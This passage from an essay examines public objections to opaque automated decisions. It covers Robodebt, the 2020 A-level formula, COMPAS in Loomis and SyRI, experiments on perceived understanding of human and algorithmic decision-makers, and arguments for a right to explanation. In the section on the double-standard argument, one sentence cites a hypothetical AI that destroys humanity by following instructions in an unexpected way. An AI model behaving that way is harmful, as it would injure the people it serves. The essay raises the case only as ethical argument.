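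The public found out about averaging fairly early. By the end of 2016, critics were attacking it as inaccurate and possibly illegal. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements, then restarted it after the Ombudsman concluded that April that it complied with the law. The government did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised that aspects of the method were unlawful. In 2020 it cancelled the debts based on averages.

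For almost three years, Robodebt continued even though its critics understood what was wrong with it. The opacity hypothesis does not easily explain the outrage in this case. If a letter had told the woman in the example that the department had divided her annual income by 26, she would have understood why it was asking for $6,500. She would probably have been angrier, because she would have seen that the method was absurd.

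However, many recipients may never have received such a letter. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that people had few ways to ask the department why they had a debt. Some of their distress could have come from not knowing, even though journalists and lawyers had worked out the method. Secrecy within government also helped the scheme survive, so opacity contributed to the harm, though it wasn't people's main objection.

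The Royal Commission recommended that where the government automates decisions, it should explain the process in plain language, publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and give people a clear way to seek a review. The commission also wanted more face-to-face help for vulnerable people and suggested a body to audit automated decisions, but it did not ask for a human to make every decision.

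### The A-level formula

Universities in England usually admit students based on their A-levels, the exams they take at about 18. The government cancelled the exams on 18 March 2020 because of the pandemic. Students would instead receive the grade they would have been most likely to achieve, according to *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a report by the exam regulator, Ofqual.

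Schools sent in a proposed grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject from strongest to weakest. Ofqual expected schools to be generous, so it adjusted, or "standardised", these grades. For most classes, its formula used the school's recent results to work out how many students should get each grade. It then altered those numbers if the current students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors, and assigned the grades in the order of the school's ranking.

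A hypothetical school has 20 history students whose earlier exam results match those of previous years' students. In the past, 10% of its history students got an A, 30% a B, 40% a C and 20% a D. The formula therefore allows two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. If the teachers proposed five As, the students they ranked third, fourth and fifth would each get a B. Even if the third student had written brilliant essays all year, the formula would take account of her work only through her rank.

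Very small classes didn't have enough past data for this, so Ofqual relied on the grades their teachers had proposed. This helped schools that taught subjects in small groups, and many of those schools were private.

Ofqual's statisticians designed the formula, although they used past data to fill in the numbers, so it was not machine-learned in the way a neural network is. Teachers also played a large part, since they supplied both the proposed grades and the rankings. But once the formula had fixed the number of As at a school, nobody could give one more student an A because she deserved it. A student who thought her grade was wrong could appeal only through her school, and only on limited grounds.

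When students received their results on 13 August, about 39% of the A-level grades were lower than their schools had proposed. Students protested, and on 17 August the public outcry, rather than a mistake in the calculations, forced the government and Ofqual to abandon the standardised grades.

### Did Ofqual explain the formula too late?

One reading of the A-level scandal is that people rejected Ofqual's published method because it was unfair. The basic idea was public months before the results. A letter in Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a file of emails released under freedom of information law, quoted Ofqual's statement that standardisation would use a school's past results. The writer objected that this would judge students by their school's record instead of their own merit, and that improving schools would lose out. On 27 July, Ofqual told schools in its *Letter to Heads of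 Centre* (2020) that it had published a short film and a factsheet with full details of the model, so that students and parents could understand it.

On the other reading, Ofqual explained too little, too late. A 2022 column in The Irish Times argues that if the workings had been available earlier, the opposition would have become clear in time to find a better solution, and it blames the British state's usual preference for secrecy. The argument has some merit, because a film about how a formula works doesn't tell a student how it will affect her grade. The film and factsheet also came out after schools had submitted their grades. Ofqual's *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) confirms that the regulator published the full interim report on results day, when it was too late to correct anything without a crisis.

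Both readings are partly true. The principle was public early enough for people to object to it, but its effects on individuals were not. Neither reading gives the opacity hypothesis much support, though. The Irish Times column suggests that if Ofqual had explained the formula sooner, people would have opposed it sooner rather than accepted it. Earlier disclosure might have prevented the harm by making people more worried.

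The way Ofqual replaced the grades is also weak evidence that students wanted humans to decide. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), each student received the higher of the school's grade and the calculated one. The remedy therefore put teachers' judgement first only where it helped the student, and it led to a sharp rise in grades. People might have reacted very differently if teachers had lowered 39% of the grades.

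### Loomis and the secret risk score

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 2016), the system was secret, but a human made the decision. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, the risk tool that Rudin criticised for its complexity. COMPAS rated Loomis as high risk on all three of its scales.

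The judge mentioned the scores when he explained why he was ruling out probation. He also cited the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under previous supervision. He imposed consecutive sentences totalling 11 years, six in confinement and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that using COMPAS had violated his right to due process. Its maker, Northpointe, treated the tool as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighed the facts about him, so he couldn't check that the score was accurate. Because of this secrecy, the two sides couldn't even agree on how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said it counted being a man as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men.

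The court ruled unanimously against Loomis, reasoning that he could see the score and check the answers behind it, such as the number of times he had been arrested. But it barred judges from using a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison somebody or how severe the sentence should be, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that include a score must warn judges that the method is secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about its treatment of minorities.

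Being able to check the answers is useful, but it doesn't show how they affect the score. If the form wrongly listed 12 arrests instead of two, Loomis could point out the mistake. But he couldn't find out how much correcting it would lower his score, if at all, or argue that the tool gave arrests too much weight.

The secret model behind COMPAS may have been quite simple. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that attempts to reconstruct it point to a roughly linear model, much like a lender's scorecard. They conclude that most criminal risk tools in use around the world appear to rely on older statistical methods instead of machine learning. They found only one advanced machine-learned tool in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. One possible reason is that criminal records contain few facts, such as age and past offences, so a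 complicated model may not predict much better than a simple one.

Judging by these findings, COMPAS seems to be opaque mainly because of commercial secrecy, although people often cite it as an example of the dangers of inscrutable AI. Northpointe (now Equivant) could probably have removed much of that opacity by publishing a table of weights. But the evidence is indirect, because the company has released limited documentation and researchers have had to infer the tool's structure from outside.

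Simplicity doesn't make a tool accurate either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, that measured the chance that each tool would rank a randomly chosen person who went on to offend or miss court as riskier than one who didn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. The six tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73.

The Irish Times column cites the statistician David Spiegelhalter's view that a judge who uses an algorithm is in practice doing much the same as one who follows sentencing guidelines. The important difference, he argues, is that people can read and debate the guidelines. On this view, Loomis had good reason to complain about secrecy, even though a human sentenced him and even if the secret algorithm was just a list of weights.

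### SyRI and the "simple decision tree"

The Dutch government similarly claimed that SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), a system it refused to disclose, was simple. SyRI combined records from different public bodies to look for signs of benefit, tax and employment fraud. It could use 17 categories of data, including people's work, housing, debts, education and health insurance.

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how SyRI worked. A processing agency replaced names and addresses with codes, then checked the combined records against a risk model. Each warning sign earned points, with more for unlikely signs, and anyone whose total reached a fixed threshold became a potential hit. The government gave the example of a benefit claimant who has several garages in one neighbourhood and registers multiple cars in a short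 time.

The agency then decoded the hits and passed them to government analysts, who looked for mistakes and decided which cases were worth investigating. A finding of increased risk could stay on a register for up to two years. The government didn't have to tell people they were on the register, but they could ask. By law, nobody could lose a benefit because of a SyRI report alone.

Civil rights groups, a trade union and two individuals challenged SyRI. They suspected that it used deep learning, which is machine learning with large neural networks. The government replied that the system compared existing facts using "a simple decision tree". It would not reveal the model, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. Google had a similar reason for hiding its ranking signals.

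The court assumed that SyRI did not currently use deep learning, but it couldn't verify the government's description without seeing the model or the warning signs. It found that people had no good way to defend themselves against a risk report, and that nobody could check whether the model was biased against poor people or immigrants. This was a serious concern because the government had used SyRI only in what it considered problem districts. The court ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life, and struck down the parts that authorised SyRI.

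The court found that having analysts review each hit did not make up for the secrecy of the model, because the way they made the final selection was secret too.

The ruling is good evidence that opacity can be the main objection to a simple system, but the court had other objections. It criticised the huge range of data SyRI could use and the lack of an independent check before each project. It also suggested that other legal safeguards might have compensated for some of the secrecy. The court supported using new technology to find fraud, so it wasn't objecting to automation as such.

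### Would disclosure or a human have prevented the harm?

The table sets out the main differences between the four cases.

| | Robodebt | A-level grades | COMPAS in *Loomis* | SyRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type of opacity** | Officials hid the method from Cabinet; recipients struggled to get answers | The principle was public, but full details came on results day | Trade secret; the model may be close to linear | State secret; the model may be a simple decision tree |
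| **Human involvement** | Little or none before the department claimed a debt | Teachers ranked students, but the formula fixed the grades | A judge decided, with the score as advice | Analysts reviewed each hit before any investigation |
| **Error** | Frequent, and provable with old payslips | Likely for unusual students, but hard to prove without an exam | Moderate accuracy in general; unknown for Loomis | Unknown, because outsiders couldn't test the model |
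| **Stakes** | Debts and severe distress | University places | Prison or probation | Privacy and a possible fraud investigation |
| **Recourse** | Recipients had to disprove the debt | Appeals through the school, on limited grounds | He could dispute the answers but not the weights | Weak, since people often didn't know about a report |

Telling the public about averaging did not stop Robodebt, but Cabinet might have stopped the scheme before the department sent any letters if it had been told that government lawyers considered the scheme unlawful. That disclosure would have informed the people who could reject the scheme, whereas the opacity hypothesis concerns disclosure meant to reassure the people who received the debts.

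A human could also have prevented most of the false debts, but only by doing more than approving the software's figures. An employee who saw that the woman's average income was $1,000 a fortnight and signed the letter would have made the same mistake as the software. To get the right answer, the employee would have had to ask the woman's employer when she was paid. Software that collected fortnightly payslips could also have calculated the debt correctly.

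Publishing the full A-level formula and its likely effects in the spring would have given people time to demand changes, but it would not have made the grades fair to the third-ranked history student. Reviewers could have helped her if they had been free to read her essays and award an extra A. Doing this for thousands of students, however, would have raised grades overall, which standardisation was meant to prevent. Without exams, Ofqual couldn't both hold grades steady and judge every student on their own work.

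Loomis already had a human judge, so adding one couldn't have answered his complaint. Publishing COMPAS's weights would have answered much of it, but may not have changed his sentence. The judge later told the court that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may be wrong about what influenced him, but if he was right, the harm to Loomis was that he couldn't challenge evidence in his own case, and only disclosure could have fixed that.

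SyRI had human reviewers too. Disclosing the model would have met the court's central objection and let outsiders check it for bias. It might also have increased the opposition, if people in the targeted districts had learned that having a low income or an immigrant background made them more likely to become suspects. Nobody outside the government knows whether the model worked that way.

Opacity may still worry people because a secret rule could be as bad as Robodebt's. If so, publishing the rule would reassure them only if it was reasonable, and would otherwise confirm their fears. This is plausible, and it fits the German experiment, in which people learned that a nursery had no free places. On this view, though, people's underlying worry is that the decision is wrong or unfair. The Australian and English cases support this weaker version of the opacity hypothesis much better than the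 claim that people mainly want to understand decisions.

These cases also only partly fit the human-absence hypothesis. Robodebt's victims needed somebody to check their actual earnings, and the A-level students wanted somebody to consider their actual work. In both cases, a human was useful for bringing facts about the individual into the decision. Loomis and the Dutch campaigners objected even though humans made or reviewed the decisions.

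### What scandals leave out

These four cases became famous because something went badly wrong or somebody sued, so they can't show how often opacity or automation causes concern. Simple rules may be overrepresented in scandals because their mistakes are easier to prove. A person can disprove an income average with one payslip, but someone whom a complex model wrongly rejects may never discover the error. If Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are right about which tools are in use, there may also have been few machine-learned systems to cause a scandal, at least in the criminal courts.

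Court cases are an imperfect guide to what worries people, because people have to frame their complaints to fit the rights they have. Loomis had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, so it made sense for him to attack the secrecy of the score. The Dutch campaigners argued that SyRI's risk reports were unlawful automated decisions under EU data protection law, because no human had played a meaningful part before the system produced them. The court left that question open because it could decide the case on privacy grounds. Its judgment about transparency therefore doesn't prove that the campaigners cared most about transparency.

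Looking only at scandals also leaves out the cases where disclosure works. If a benefits agency publishes a draft rule, learns that it would create false debts for seasonal workers and quietly drops it, no royal commission follows and hardly anybody remembers the rule.

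## Are human decision-makers any easier to understand?

Loomis complained that he couldn't find out how COMPAS had weighed the facts about him, but he couldn't see directly how the judge had weighed them either. If people accept this in judges, perhaps opacity isn't what bothers them about machines.

### The double-standard argument

The philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues made the best-known version of this objection in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). Applied to the opacity hypothesis, it has two premises and a conclusion:

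1. Human decisions are about as opaque as those of machine-learned models.
2. People accept human decisions anyway.
3. So either opacity isn't what people object to in machines, or they hold machines to a stricter standard than humans.

Zerilli and colleagues believe that there is a double standard and that it is hard to justify. They support a legal right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision, but they think it should be the sort of explanation a human would give.

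The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explaining behaviour by a thing's physics, by its design, and by its beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, those reasons are a good explanation even though they leave out what her neurons did. Similarly, a bank could give an applicant a counterfactual explanation without describing the inside of its model.

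In 2018 a committee of the UK's House of Lords thought that no AI system should make decisions with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of them, even if this delayed the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues reply that human experts can't meet such a standard either. For example, appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's opinion of whether a witness was honest, because the judge saw the witness in person. A judge may write that the witness seemed evasive, but nobody can retrace how the judge formed that impression.

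### Do people know why they decided?

The evidence that human decisions are opaque comes largely from psychology. In a famous review, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked why they did something, people usually answer easily, but they infer the answer from everyday theories of cause and effect. Their answer will be right if the real cause was noticeable and seems plausible.

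On this view, a loan officer who refuses an applicant because of a missed payment will probably give that as her reason, and be right. If the applicant's scruffy coat put her off instead, she will probably still cite the missed payment and sincerely believe that it was her reason.

In an experiment by Bem and McConnell, which Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who felt they had a free choice tended to move towards the view they had argued for. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they claimed to have held their new opinion all along. People in a control group remembered their earlier opinions accurately.

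In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study, shoppers chose between pairs of stockings that they didn't know were identical. They tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. In a later experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, which Peters (2022) describes in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. Most didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

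Critics have attacked Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion almost since they published it. In 1978, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller complained that the review never defined the mental processes it said people can't report. They also reanalysed one of the supporting studies, which they thought had used the wrong statistical tests, and found clear evidence that its participants had some access to their own thinking. John Adair and Barry Spinner, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), called the review selective. They also argued that participants might have been responding to cues about what the experimenters wanted. For example, a shopper might deny that position affected her choice because admitting it to a researcher would sound silly.

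More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) has questioned what the stocking study was testing, arguing that researchers have confused the process of deciding with its causes. A shopper may know that she compared the fabrics and chose the last pair without knowing why it appealed to her. Introspection only has to reveal what went through her mind, while finding the cause would take reasoning about her behaviour.

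The loan officer may likewise report accurately that she compared the applicant's income with the size of the loan, and still not know that the coat made her less generous. Judges and loan officers also usually give their reasons after they have decided. Russo, Johnson and Stephens found in 1989 that people who described their thinking after finishing a task forgot or invented a substantial part of it, whatever the task.

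The evidence shows that people often miss subtle influences on their decisions, but it doesn't show that they are as opaque as a neural network, which the argument requires. Peters points out that Zerilli and colleagues move from the claim that people are frequently mistaken about their motives to the much stronger claim that human decisions are no more transparent than algorithmic ones. There is also no common scale for comparing a judge who misreports one influence in ten with a network that has a billion weights.

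### Do people accept opaque humans?

The premise that people accept opacity in human decision-makers is also doubtful. In the American bail experiment, interpretability raised the perceived fairness of judges as much as that of algorithms, which wouldn't have happened if people were happy with judges they couldn't understand.

Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, tested whether people hold machines to a stricter standard. They ran three experiments with about 200 people each (detailed in *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box*). One was about a man sentenced to five years for stealing a car, after either a judge or an algorithm assessed him as likely to reoffend. The others were about screening job applicants from recorded video interviews and diagnosing illness from medical scans. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed, for instance, that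 the judge or algorithm "should have to explain exactly what information was considered". Higher averages mean a stronger demand for transparency.

| | Human decides | Algorithm decides | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Criminal justice** | 5.17 | 5.79 | 0.62 |
| **Recruiting** | 4.73 | 5.66 | 0.93 |
| **Medicine** | 5.43 | 5.77 | 0.34 |

People demanded more transparency from the algorithm in all three cases, so the double standard is real, but it is a difference of degree. Every average for a human was also above the midpoint of 4, so people wanted judges, recruiters and radiologists to explain themselves too. They may have less reason to complain about humans in everyday life if they think they already know roughly how a judge or a doctor makes decisions.

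### The illusion of understanding a judge

Bonezzi and colleagues suspected that people overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers. Psychologists had already found this kind of overconfidence about mechanical devices, natural phenomena and public policies, and they call it the illusion of explanatory depth. People feel they know how something works until someone asks them to explain it in detail, and then they notice the gaps.

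To test for it, the team asked about 1,200 people how well they understood the way a human or an algorithm assesses a prisoner's risk of reoffending, evaluates a video interview, or diagnoses arthritis from a scan. Half of them gave a rating straight away. The others first had to write out the process in detail, putting the word "GAP" wherever they didn't know a step. The average ratings, again out of 7, were:

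| | Human, rated straight away | Algorithm, rated straight away | Human, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge** | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| **Recruiter** | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| **Radiologist** | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People thought they understood the judge much better than the algorithm, but most of that difference disappeared when they tried to explain the process. Their confidence fell by more than two points for the judge and by less than one for the algorithm. For recruiters, a gap of 0.8 points remained.

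The proposed cause is projection. When people wonder how a judge assesses a prisoner, they imagine how they would do it themselves and assume the judge does something similar. They are less likely to make this assumption about an algorithm, because it seems less like them.

If this is right, changing people's confidence in their own ability to do the task should change how well they think they understand the judge, but not the algorithm. In another experiment, the team told some participants that assessing the risk of reoffending is easy and that ordinary people are good at it, and told others that it is very difficult and that ordinary people are bad at it. Everyone then rated their understanding of a judge or an algorithm, tried to explain the process, and rated their understanding again.

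Participants who were told that the task was easy initially rated their understanding of the judge at 4.64 and of the algorithm at 3.96. After they tried to explain the process, the ratings were almost identical, at 3.26 and 3.23. Among participants who were told that the task was hard, the judge had no advantage even at first, with ratings of 3.76 for the judge and 3.99 for the algorithm. Telling people that the task was easy rather than hard raised their initial ratings of the judge by almost a point but hardly affected their ratings of the algorithm, as projection predicts.

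The team also tried to interrupt projection by asking some people to write about how they differed from a radiologist or from an algorithm. People who didn't do this task rated their understanding of the radiologist at 4.17 and of the algorithm at 3.23. The task lowered the radiologist's rating to 3.25, about the same as the algorithm's, which didn't change significantly.

These experiments measured how confident people were in their understanding, and nobody checked whether their written explanations were correct. Some people may really have understood judges better than algorithms and lost confidence because writing out the details was hard. The remaining gap for recruiters might reflect real knowledge, since many people have been through a job interview. Participants also had no information about how the judge or the algorithm worked, whereas an applicant who has received a letter with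 reasons has less need to guess.

### How much does the illusion affect trust?

People can feel that they understand a decision-maker and still worry about the decision. The final experiment by Bonezzi and colleagues came closest to testing whether the two are connected. In it, 300 people imagined applying for a job and failing a video screening, then rated how well they understood the process and how much they would trust the decision. Some of those who read about a human recruiter began by writing about how they differed from recruiters.

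| | Understanding | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Recruiter** | 5.61 | 4.05 |
| **Recruiter, after writing about differences** | 4.58 | 3.63 |
| **Algorithm** | 4.09 | 2.88 |

People trusted the recruiter more than the algorithm by about 1.2 points. In a mediation analysis, the method Chen and colleagues used to study beliefs about accuracy, the feeling of understanding explained 0.44 of those points, or 37%. Similarly, the writing task removed about two-thirds of the recruiter's advantage in understanding but only about a third of the advantage in trust.

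So the illusion seems to matter, but people had other reasons to prefer the recruiter. Young (2022) suggests one in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, an article for the British Psychological Society. Becoming a judge takes many years and the competition is fierce, so people may trust a judge's record without caring how she thinks. Young expects an algorithm with a good track record to reassure people in the same way.

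Projection can also make people trust humans less. Bonezzi and colleagues note that someone who knows she would be tempted to favour applicants like herself may expect a human recruiter to do the same, and so prefer an algorithm. This may partly explain why some people would rather face a red-light camera than a police officer.

### Questioning people and holding them to their reasons

Even if human and machine decisions were equally opaque, there could be good reasons to demand more of machines. One is that people can be questioned. Berjon's *Fear the Black Box* responds to a writer who had argued that AI is no more of a black box than a doctor is. Berjon argues that patients and colleagues expect a doctor to explain her reasoning in steps somebody else could follow, not to report the order in which her neurons fired. If she is wrong, they can then find the step where she made the mistake.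 When a machine-learned model produces a surprising diagnosis, it can be hard to tell whether the diagnosis is brilliant or the result of a bug.

This reply works even if the doctor is mistaken about what first made her think of the disease. Her colleagues can check whether the symptoms support the diagnosis without knowing how she reached it. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) apply a similar idea to algorithms in *All you need is…. justification*. They argue that an algorithm should help people understand why its decision is correct, and that this serves fairness, trust and the ability to contest decisions better than transparency does.

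However, questioning is only useful if people judge the answers critically. Zerilli and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and others in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if she said it was "because I have to make copies". That reason is empty, much like the reference to "applicable regulations" in the German letters. A biased loan officer can also usually find something in an applicant's file that would justify a refusal.

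Peters gives a different reason for taking human explanations seriously. When people state a reason, they often commit themselves to it and adjust their later behaviour to match, which makes the explanation more accurate. Suppose a loan officer tells an applicant that she refused him because his income was below $40,000. Even if that wasn't the real cause, she now has a reason to refuse the next applicant who earns less than that, and her colleagues can object if she doesn't.

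A post-hoc explanation of a model has no such effect. It can identify income as decisive, but it doesn't change the model's weights, and the model may approve the next applicant with an income of $38,000. The model will normally treat two identical files identically, which a tired loan officer might not, but its decisions need not match what the bank told the applicant. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent for this reason, and accepts that algorithms could still be more trustworthy overall.

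### Familiar mistakes and repeated mistakes

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that an AI system may be as transparent as a human but argues that its opacity may still be more worrying. Human minds evolved slowly and work in broadly similar ways, so what people can't see in each other is at least familiar. Opaque AI systems develop quickly, from different data and for different purposes, so their hidden workings may be stranger and more dangerous. Hill's most dramatic example is an AI that destroys humanity while following its instructions in an unexpected way. A more ordinary example is a model that discriminates in new ways that nobody thinks to look for.

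Mistakes can also be more harmful when one model makes all the decisions. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 5% of the applicants who would repay a loan. If their loan officers make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all three refuse the same good applicant is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. If all three banks use the same model and the same data, the chance is one in 20. The banks make the same number of mistakes in both cases, but with a shared model they all wrongly refuse the same people.

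Loan officers' mistakes are related. If officers at all three banks share a prejudice, an applicant they dislike may do no better by trying elsewhere. Hill counts the uniformity of human minds in their favour, but it makes this problem worse. Banks could also use different models, and a mistake that one model repeats thousands of times may be easier to find and correct than the separate habits of a thousand officers.

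Zerilli and colleagues reject the argument from scale for another reason. A supreme court's ruling binds a whole country, so a human decision can also affect millions. They think the standard of transparency should depend on the stakes, not on whether a human or a machine decides. The principle is fair, but it could still justify stricter rules for a bank's model than for a single loan officer, because the model decides far more cases.

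### Günther and Kasirzadeh's defence

The philosophers Günther and Kasirzadeh defended a double standard in 2022. They accept that explanations in terms of reasons are often enough, but argue that people sometimes need to know how a machine is designed. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the plane's stability software, which then pushed the nose down. In Dennett's terms, the software "believed" that the plane was climbing too steeply. But this explanation leaves out the most important fact, that the designers had let the system depend so heavily on one sensor.

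Investigators can examine software in ways they can't examine a pilot's brain, and engineers can redesign the software. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people are more responsible for what algorithms do than for what other humans do, and should therefore demand more transparency from algorithms by default. They also mention that humans, unlike machines, have a right to privacy, which protects them from intrusive kinds of transparency.

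They also argue that there may be no reasons to report for some models' decisions. An image classifier might recognise dogs using a complicated mathematical combination of pixels that corresponds to no human concept. Rudin's objection to imitations would then apply to any explanation in ordinary words. The double standard would be unavoidable in such cases, because only a technical explanation would be accurate.

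The Boeing example shows that experts, but not necessarily passengers, need access to a system's design. The software that failed was not a machine-learned model, and engineers could understand it once they looked. The argument about pixels is more relevant to opacity, though it matters less for loans, where the inputs usually have plain meanings. Both arguments are about what people should demand of machines, and neither shows why machines worry people.

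### Opacity that people perceive

People can only react to how opaque a decision seems, which may differ from how opaque it is. If a judge seems understandable and an algorithm doesn't, perceived opacity could cause people to worry about the algorithm even when they know equally little about both. The double-standard argument therefore doesn't refute the opacity hypothesis.

This complicates the grid of four loan refusals. The officer who gives no reason belongs in the opaque row, but people may not see her as opaque if they assume she had a reason, as the German letters suggested. Replacing a model that gives no reason with an officer who gives none would then reduce worry partly by making the decision seem easier to understand, so some of the apparent evidence for the human-absence hypothesis would be evidence about perceived opacity. Judging by the recruiting experiment, though, perceived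 understanding accounts for well under half of people's preference for a human.

If the fairness gap comes from people's illusion that they understand human decision-makers, a court could narrow it without explaining its algorithm, by asking people to write down exactly how a judge decides on bail. They would probably find that they couldn't, and the judge would lose some of her advantage in perceived fairness. Bonezzi and colleagues showed that this exercise reduces people's sense of understanding, but they didn't test whether it also changes how fair people think the judge is.

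## What is wrong with a decision nobody can explain?

Experiments can show how much unexplained decisions worry people, but not whether such decisions wrong anyone. Some philosophers argue that they do, because a person who gets no reasons can't correct mistakes or plan her life, and because people with power over others owe them reasons.

We can test all three arguments on the same refused loan. Dana, a self-employed courier, asks a bank for $12,000 to buy a van. A machine-learning model rejects her application without any human involvement, and nobody at the bank can say why.

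### Correcting a mistake

Suppose Dana's credit file lists a default that belongs to another customer with the same name. She would have repaid the loan, so the refusal is a mistake. The contestation argument says:

1. Any system that decides thousands of loans will get some of them wrong.
2. Someone who suffers a serious mistake should have a fair chance to get it corrected.
3. Dana has no fair chance unless she can find out what the refusal was based on.
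4. So the bank should be able to tell her.

The third premise is the most open to question, because the bank could offer to decide again instead of explaining. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, accepts that people could challenge an opaque system's decisions this way, by asking for a human or another system to double-check them. That would help Dana if the model had made an unlucky guess, but a loan officer who reads the same credit file will find the same default. Dana knows the debt isn't hers, but she can't say so until somebody mentions it.

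Mistakes of this kind can be absurd and still hard to spot from outside. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a system that assessed whether ill people qualified for a carer paid for by the state. One question was whether the person had any foot problems, and an assessor answered no for an amputee. Anyone who saw that answer would understand the mistake, but a person told only that they had been refused care would have no way to spot it.

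Sometimes a decision-maker has accurate information but uses it wrongly. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) gives the example of employers who use credit scores to judge whether applicants are trustworthy, although it is doubtful that the scores measure this well. A rejected applicant who is told only that her credit score counted against her, and not why, probably won't know that it was meant to measure trustworthiness, so she can't object that it does this badly.

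Evidence of unfairness may also be useless to people who can't interpret it. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer turned him down. All the applications included a personality test, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest rating. Behm had recently been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the responsible federal agency. Vredenburgh doubts that most people whose father wasn't a lawyer would have complained on the same evidence.

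None of this requires a complete account of the model. Vredenburgh points out that once campaigners had publicised how Robodebt estimated people's incomes, recipients could correct false debts without knowing how the department had handled their own case. But the explanation has to be true. If a post-hoc explanation wrongly attributes the decision to Dana's income, she will collect invoices while the other customer's default stays on her file.

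### Planning a life

Now suppose the credit file is accurate and the model is right that Dana is a poor risk. She has no mistake to correct, but she still wants a van. She doesn't know whether to pay off her credit card, wait until her business is older, or give up and look for a job with a company that owns its vans. The autonomy argument is about this problem:

1. It matters morally that people can shape their lives through their own plans and choices.
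2. To plan for a decision that could change her life, a person needs to know what affects it.
3. Nobody can tell Dana what affects the bank's decisions.
4. So the bank's opacity harms her, even if its decisions are accurate and fair.

Vaassen tests the conclusion with an imaginary system called GOV-1, which selects candidates for every government job from a questionnaire. It chooses better than any team of humans or any other algorithm. Rejected candidates can ask for a non-AI system to reconsider them, the government takes responsibility for mistakes, and people trust the results. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers, so a student who wants a government job can't tell whether to aim for high grades or a year abroad, or whether she was wrong to leave the student union to take an extra maths course. She also can't judge whether the job is worth what she would have to give up for it.

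The example removes most other reasons to object to opacity. Improving GOV-1's accuracy wouldn't help the student, since it is already the best system available. Vaassen counts not knowing how to change the result as part of opacity. A human committee that never revealed its criteria would do the same harm, so the argument applies to people as much as to machines.

It also doesn't require anyone to understand how the model works internally. Telling Dana that her application activated node 64879508 would be accurate but wouldn't help her. She needs to know about patterns that hold across many cases, for instance that the bank nearly always refuses people who have been self-employed for less than two years. She also needs several options, because the change that is smallest in the model's terms might be the hardest for her to make. Vaassen notes that some people would find it easier to get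 a better-paid job than to move to another postcode.

Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on a broader interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to have a say in what the rules are, to adjust one's behaviour to them, and to hold decision-makers to account when they misapply them. The model case of someone who lacks all three abilities is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what he is accused of. The interest is strongest in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, and she includes private ones that distribute goods people need for a fair chance in life.

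If the bank told everyone what its model rewards, applicants might learn to look creditworthy without becoming any more likely to repay. Vaassen admits this is a real drawback. If students learned that GOV-1 favoured members of debating clubs, they would join just to get a job, and membership would become a worse sign of ability. Knowing that an expensive private university helped would also be most useful to applicants who could afford to attend one.

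Vredenburgh would reduce the risk of gaming by having decision-makers explain what tends to cause the outcome they care about. The bank would tell Dana what makes borrowers more likely to repay, and she could then become a better borrower. But if the model depends on something else, she could do everything the bank advised and still be refused. So Vredenburgh wants people to learn the relevant rules too, which brings back some of the risk.

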